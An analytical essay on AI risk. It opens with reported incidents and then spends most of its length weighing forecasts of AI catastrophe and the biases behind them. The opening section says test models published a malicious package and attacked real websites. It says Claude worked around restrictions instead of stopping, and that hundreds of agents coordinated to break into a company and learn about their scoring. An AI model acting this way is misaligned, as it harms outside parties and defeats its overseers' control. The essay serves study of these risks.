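Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for similar behaviour and found four cases in which a model had reached the open internet during a test, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One model published a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a configuration error.

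Those attacks fit the definition of a mistake fairly well, because Anthropic had told the model that its targets were imaginary. A person who fired a gun on a film set after the crew said it was loaded with blanks would have a similar defence.

The incidents described in Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, are harder to explain this way. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

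### Careless testers or misbehaving agents

In *Misleading Metaphors and Real Risks* (2026), computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blames the people who ran the tests, as does Hiltzik in his Los Angeles Times column. Plenty of evidence supports this view. Companies chose to test systems with hacking skills and failed to keep them isolated. In the four Anthropic cases, the models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with released products.

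On the other reading, human error explains how the agents got the opportunity but not what they did with it. An error rate for these agents would measure how often they failed at their assigned tasks. Nobody would have predicted from it that hundreds of them would organise an attack on an outside company to understand a scoring system. METR wants investigators to examine the motives behind such incidents and how training produced those motives.

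The closest human baseline for this behaviour is the rate of cheating. Students share answers, and some would look at a marking scheme left on a teacher's desk, but it would be extraordinary for 700 of 1,200 candidates in separate rooms to find one another during an exam and break into another organisation's offices. Human cheats also worry about expulsion or prison, which an AI agent has no obvious reason to fear.

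The two readings are compatible, because poor isolation and a tendency in the agents to get around restrictions can both contribute to the same incident. The remedy, though, depends on the cause. Better isolation should solve the problem if poor isolation was all that went wrong. But if training has given the agents a tendency to get around restrictions, isolation will reduce the damage in the laboratory, and the tendency will remain when customers use the agents in places that aren't isolated.

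An experiment could help separate them. Researchers could place agents with different training in sandboxes that have the same gap in their defences. If nearly all the agents used the gap, the test would be the main thing to fix. If some stopped at the restriction and reported it while others went through, the difference would have to come from the agents. Anthropic's October cases already give some support to the second possibility, since a restriction was in place and Claude usually did not treat it as a reason to stop. But those are the cases that someone noticed, and a model that stopped would not have caused an incident to report.

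### What the incidents can and cannot support

The incidents prove that existing AI agents can find one another despite attempts to isolate them, cooperate for days towards an end that their developers did not intend, and attack an outside company along the way.

They are much weaker evidence about how often it happens. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. That is close to the rate of road deaths per mile, but the two rates aren't comparable, because every mile gives a driver some chance to crash, while most of the transcripts presumably came from runs in which the model had no opportunity to attack a stranger's computer. The rate per opportunity would be one in ten if 40 runs had offered one, and one in a million if four million had. Nobody has published the number of opportunities, and for OpenAI's incident, even the total number of agent runs is unpublished.

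The 700 agents don't make up for this, because they weren't independent tests. They shared a message board, so one agent's idea could spread to the rest. About 58% of all the agents joined, but that figure comes from one week in one evaluation. The other 500 may have declined to take part or may have been busy with something else.

The damage in these cases was limited, which is somewhat reassuring. None of the agents set out to hurt anyone or take control of a power station or a weapon, so these cases are far from the conditions that the RAND researchers thought extinction would require. But the limited damage is weak evidence that the safeguards would have stopped agents with a more harmful aim. The agents at Hugging Face were apparently after information about a test, and they had no reason to do more harm than was needed to get it.

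A useful rate of misbehavior for AI agents would require a count of their chances to misbehave, just as a crash rate requires a count of miles driven. Companies could record how often an agent meets a restriction and how often it then stops, asks a person or works around the restriction. They could then give human contractors the same tasks and restrictions and compare the results. METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers.

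Anthropic has begun to build part of what such a count would need. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor. When an agent aggressively tries to probe or escape a test environment, the monitor blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent tests run in its own sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking out to reach something forbidden, though models had exploited several misconfigured sandboxes without compromising any outside system. Publishing the number of blocked attempts alongside the number of runs would give outsiders a first estimate of how often agents make such attempts, at least for those the monitor recognises.

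## Forecasts of doom and how far their record counts against them

Every estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe is a forecast, because researchers can count how often AI agents misbehave but can't count AI catastrophes. The forecaster-error argument is based on the poor record of the people who make these forecasts.

### A century of failed alarms

Ten days after Coxon resigned, the political scientist John Mueller placed the warnings about AI in a long history of predicted catastrophes. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) begins after the First World War, when a British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, the novelist H. G. Wells thought the end of all life was near and unavoidable, the ambassador Joseph Grew was certain of a war with the Soviet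 Union, and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected wars to keep getting worse. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau predicted a nuclear world war and added, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it."

According to Mueller, alarmists later turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and were left with AI when those threats subsided. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* adds a magazine's 1964 claim that the world had entered an age of famine, and warnings from the early 1970s that the Earth could not support four billion people, though it now supports eight billion.

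Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, writes that Hubinger's 10% seems "plucked out of thin air" and that nobody was curious about how Hubinger reached it. Ball is just as unimpressed by hopeful industry forecasts, such as the suggestion by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. In his later essay, Ball says the real counter-argument concerns how the debate is framed rather than the numbers, because the industry has been free to set the terms of the debate.

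Vermeer likened predictions of extinction to prophecies because nobody can test their assumptions. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that his RAND team doubted whether estimates of a 0 to 10% chance of extinction by 2100 were of much use to policymakers. The same criticism applies to an estimate of zero, because a confident forecast of safety also depends on untested assumptions about what future AI will be able to do.

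### What false alarms can prove

How much should a record of false alarms reduce trust in a new alarm? Suppose 1 in 100 new technologies is dangerous, and commentators raise the alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, 10 are dangerous, and commentators raise the alarm about 9 of them. They also raise it about 297 of the 990 safe ones.

About 97% of the alarms are false, which is a dreadful record. Yet a technology that causes an alarm has a 9 in 306 chance of being dangerous, or 2.9%, nearly three times the 1% chance for a technology picked at random. The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is

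The odds of danger after an alarm equal the odds before it, multiplied by the share of dangerous cases that cause an alarm and divided by the share of safe cases that cause one.

In the example, the ratio in brackets is 3. If commentators had raised the alarm about 90% of the safe technologies too, the ratio would be 1, and an alarm would leave the chance of danger at 1%. A poor record can therefore mean that a warning is no evidence of danger, but a warning would lower the estimate only if people raised the alarm less often about dangerous technologies than about safe ones.

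Mueller's list isn't enough to work out the ratio. It contains some false alarms, but it leaves out safe developments that worried nobody and dangerous developments, whether or not people noticed the danger. For extinction, the list could only contain failed predictions, because a correct one would have left nobody to record it. The record of 77 years without nuclear war has the same problem.

Some of the alarms were also partly right. People who feared the next European war were wrong that it would end civilisation, but it killed about 60 million people. Someone who believed half of their warnings would have been better prepared than someone who dismissed them as hysteria. CSIS's examples include a pundit's 2019 warning about the next pandemic. Whatever was wrong with the predicted toll, a pandemic began within a year and killed millions.

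Morgenthau's credibility suffered as the years went by without a nuclear war, but Mueller points out that people who gave a 10% chance of extinction can say they were "90 percent right" if humanity is still here in ten years. Surviving the decade would be weak evidence against them. Someone who now thinks Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be correct should still give Hubinger's figure a 47% chance of being correct if humanity survives the decade.

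A large set of such forecasts is much easier to test. If forecasters gave each of fifty unrelated disasters a 10% chance and none happened, either the forecasts were badly wrong or an outcome with a probability of only 0.5% had occurred. The warnings about AI can't be scored this way, because they all concern the same event.

### Warnings that were right and warnings that worked

The record also includes alarms that people should have heeded. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the best-known pessimists about AI, gives examples in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). There were signs of trouble with the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger before it exploded in 1986, and American intelligence agencies had warnings of al-Qaeda activity before September 2001.

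He doesn't conclude that people should act on every warning. Preventing the Challenger disaster would have meant dealing with every problem that looked as serious at the time as the seals did, and the intelligence warnings were among a thousand others. Anyone who counts false alarms should also count missed disasters such as these.

Experts have also underestimated dangers. When the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that a nuclear chain reaction could be used to make weapons, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" and thought the possibility too remote to investigate. Physicists later expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

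Other predictions may have failed because people listened. Mueller himself quotes with approval a New York Times editorial's claim that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". But people usually decide to because someone has warned them, and if the restraint works, the warning looks like a false alarm. The famine predictions may be an example. In the same years, plant breeders developed much more productive wheat and rice with money from foundations and governments worried about hunger.

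Successes of this kind are hard to credit. Yudkowsky quotes the writer Nassim Taleb, who points out that the cost of a precaution is easy to calculate, but nobody can be sure whether it prevented a disaster or no disaster was coming. The same uncertainty lets any failed prophet claim to have saved the world. That claim deserves belief only when someone can point to a particular measure that the warning prompted and explain how it would have prevented the harm. For example, chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. Morgenthau would have a harder time claiming credit, because he said that nothing could be done.

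### Biases in both directions

Psychologists have documented many ways people misjudge risks, and each side in the AI debate can find some that seem to explain the other's mistakes. Yudkowsky's chapter is useful because it covers some biases that would make estimates of extinction risk too low and others that would make them too high.

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples. Those who live on flood plains often treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Nobody remembers an extinction, so this habit should make extinction seem less likely than it is. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 52%. Learning about a technology's benefits also tends to make people judge its risks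 to be smaller, even if the two are unrelated.

Other people's calm can be misleading too. In one experiment, smoke entered a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those waiting with two actors who had agreed to ignore it.

Vivid stories have the opposite effect, because adding detail can make a prediction seem more likely even though it makes the prediction less likely. One group of analysts at a forecasting conference estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its event could happen only if the first group's did.

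*AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write, is open to this criticism. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) recounts an ending in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, sets them off with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones. That exact sequence is very unlikely. But Alexander's estimate of a one in five to one in three chance of extinction doesn't depend on it, because an AI might kill everyone in some other way. Long reassurances have the same weakness as long stories, because if safety depends on five separate protections all holding, the failure of any one could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

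Some biases can move an estimate either way. When people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 65 and then guessed what percentage of United Nations members were African, their median guess was 45%. When it stopped at 15, the median was 25%. Hubinger's 10% may well have the same effect on people who have heard it and adjust up or down from there.

People are also very overconfident. In one study, volunteers answered factual questions with ranges that they were 98% confident contained the right answers. The answers fell outside the ranges 43% of the time instead of 2%. Yudkowsky admits that he once gave a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. By 2008 he considered that statement "complete gibberish".

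This ought to worry people at both extremes, because their estimates imply great confidence about something that has never happened. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of doom that range from under 0.01% for LeCun to over 95% for Yudkowsky and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, though they don't all mean the same thing by doom.

Nobody knows how to combine the biases into an overall correction, and someone who believes in an AI catastrophe because of films may still be right. Yudkowsky warns that learning about biases can make people reason worse if they look for them only in their opponents, and he advises settling factual errors before looking for biases.

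### What forecasters and AI researchers estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates by having people with opposing views argue. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, that brought together experts on the various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the tournament's 2023 report, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of structured debate hardly narrowed the gap.

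A more accurate record would be a reason to trust one group over the other. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more badly. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

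But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Forecasters who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly.

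The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress are relevant, but less than they might seem. Suppose a superforecaster thought there was a 50% chance of very powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.76% chance that it would then cause extinction, for a total of 0.38%. Becoming certain that powerful AI is coming would only double the total, to 0.76%. To reach the experts' 3%, the superforecaster would also have to think the AI about four times as likely to cause extinction, and a mathematics competition provides little evidence about that.

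*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters likewise underestimated progress on mathematics tests. Regular scoring makes people more accurate on questions that resolve within a year or two. No one yet knows whether it can also make them more accurate on questions about the distant future.

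Surveys reach far more people but give them less time to think. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question, which set no date, asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. A minority of very high answers made the mean more than three times the median, so the headline figure depends heavily on which average is used. In the 2024 round, over half of respondents gave at least 10%.

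The people who ran the 2023 survey acknowledge that AI researchers, though experts on AI, have no known special skill at forecasting. The wording of a question also matters. In another study, changing how the question was asked shifted college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. The estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of other very unlikely events as examples.

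Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% beforehand, but people who attend such events are probably more worried than most. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 models from 33 developers. Their answers are hardly 241 independent opinions, because language models' errors are strongly correlated and the models have presumably learned from much of what people have written about the question.

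*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This is good evidence that the worry is widespread among them, but it does little to narrow the range, because a person could favour slowing down at a 1% risk or a 50% risk.

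### How the choice of past cases changes the answer

A forecaster can count how often similar cases in the past ended badly, rather than ask for opinions. Freitas-Groff did this in 2023 for AI that exceeds human abilities, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. The next table gives some of his results for the chance of human extinction over fifty years. The averages give more weight to the cases he found more informative.

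| Reference class | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Species that met a far more intelligent one, as large animals met humans | 0% to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed to threaten humanity | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Accidents with existing AI systems, scaled up to the whole population | 0% to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0% to 0.06% | 0.005% |

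The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Someone who thinks of AI as a new intelligent species will be very worried, while someone who groups it with asteroids will not, even though neither has learned anything about AI itself.

Even within one class, the answer depends on how the forecaster counts. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero, but it would be rash to conclude that none ever could. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical correction. If n threatening inventions have caused no extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is

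0.5 ÷ (n + 1).

The top of his range corresponds to about seven broad categories of invention, and the bottom to 81 individual ones. Splitting "weapons" into gas, germs and bombs therefore makes the next invention look safer, even though the historical record is the same.

Mueller's examples of chemical and nuclear weapons belong in this class. As a baseline, they would support an estimate between 0.6% and 6%, not zero. Much of that estimate comes from the correction, however, and a forecaster who started out more optimistic would get a lower figure. Freitas-Groff acknowledges this and calls the exercise rough.

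Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with a new set of cases. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to see which one a person needs to reach a high or low estimate. By the tests of a good baseline, asteroids are a poor match for AI because they don't plan or respond to defences. Extinct animals are also a poor match because they didn't design the humans who hunted them and couldn't have studied them beforehand.

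His overall estimates of extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources such an AI would come to control run from 5% to 60%. He expects the probability of an existential catastrophe to lie between the two ranges.

### Christiano's forecast

In Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano gave one of the most alarming forecasts to date. He helped invent the standard method of training AI with human feedback, led AI safety at the American government's AI Safety Institute, and had just joined OpenAI's board. *Driverless*, by the journalist Paul Wells (2026), quotes his opening statement that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that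 many people would die. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

A few days later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and at significantly more than 10% if developers went at full speed. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that at full speed, in at least three out of ten cases where superintelligence arrived within the year, a takeover would follow in that same year. A sceptic can therefore dispute either how soon superintelligence will come or how often it would lead to disaster.

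Ball could fairly object that Christiano's numbers are judgements too. They are better explained than Hubinger's, because Christiano describes the steps he is worried about, but they aren't based on a count of past cases. The Bayesian rule still gives some reason to take him seriously, because an alarm about the near future is more informative when it comes from someone who seldom raises one. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He was never complacent, though, as the list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* already had him at 46%.

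Christiano's forecast will be easier to test than Hubinger's, but only if developers ignore it. If they carry on at full speed for three years without a takeover, someone who had thought Christiano and a firm sceptic equally credible should then favour the sceptic by about two to one. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms for now. If they do and no takeover follows, nobody will be able to tell whether his forecast was wrong or the pause prevented one.

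### A low estimate or a wide range

Unreliable forecasts are a reason for a wide range of estimates. To conclude from them that the risk is low, someone has to show that forecasters mostly exaggerate. Mueller's list is some evidence that they do when predicting war. But forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve, and nobody has been able to check their estimates of the danger.

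A wide range can also lead to a higher overall figure than people expect. Suppose a listener gives Hubinger's 10% only one chance in ten of being right, and otherwise believes the risk is 0.01%. The overall risk is then

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.01% ≈ 1%.

Nearly all of the listener's overall estimate comes from Hubinger's figure, even though the listener thinks that figure is probably wrong. To get an estimate below 0.1%, the listener would have to give Hubinger's figure less than about a 1% chance of being right, and people seldom have good grounds for being 99% sure of anything on this subject.

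One objection is that anyone could then raise the total by announcing a frightening number. Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger makes a threat so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. The defence is to give weight to reasons rather than to people, so that a number with no argument behind it counts for almost nothing. Freitas-Groff thinks AI is different because ordinary reference classes already give a risk worth worrying about, though most of them don't support a probability of doom above 50%.

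There is also a dispute about how to combine estimates that differ this much. The ordinary average of 0.01% and 10% is about 5%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is about 0.3%. The ordinary average makes sense if one forecaster is right and nobody knows which. The geometric mean is better suited to forecasters who each hold part of the evidence, and it keeps one extreme answer from dominating. Freitas-Groff reports both averages, which differ by a factor of about 13 in the case of species that met a more intelligent species.

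A sceptic who wants a low estimate therefore needs evidence about AI as well as about forecasters. The RAND study of what extinction would require is evidence of this kind, and a proven method of controlling systems more capable than people would be too. Mueller's history can't replace such evidence, but it is a good reason to ask how Hubinger and Christiano got their numbers, and how anyone who says the number is close to zero got theirs.
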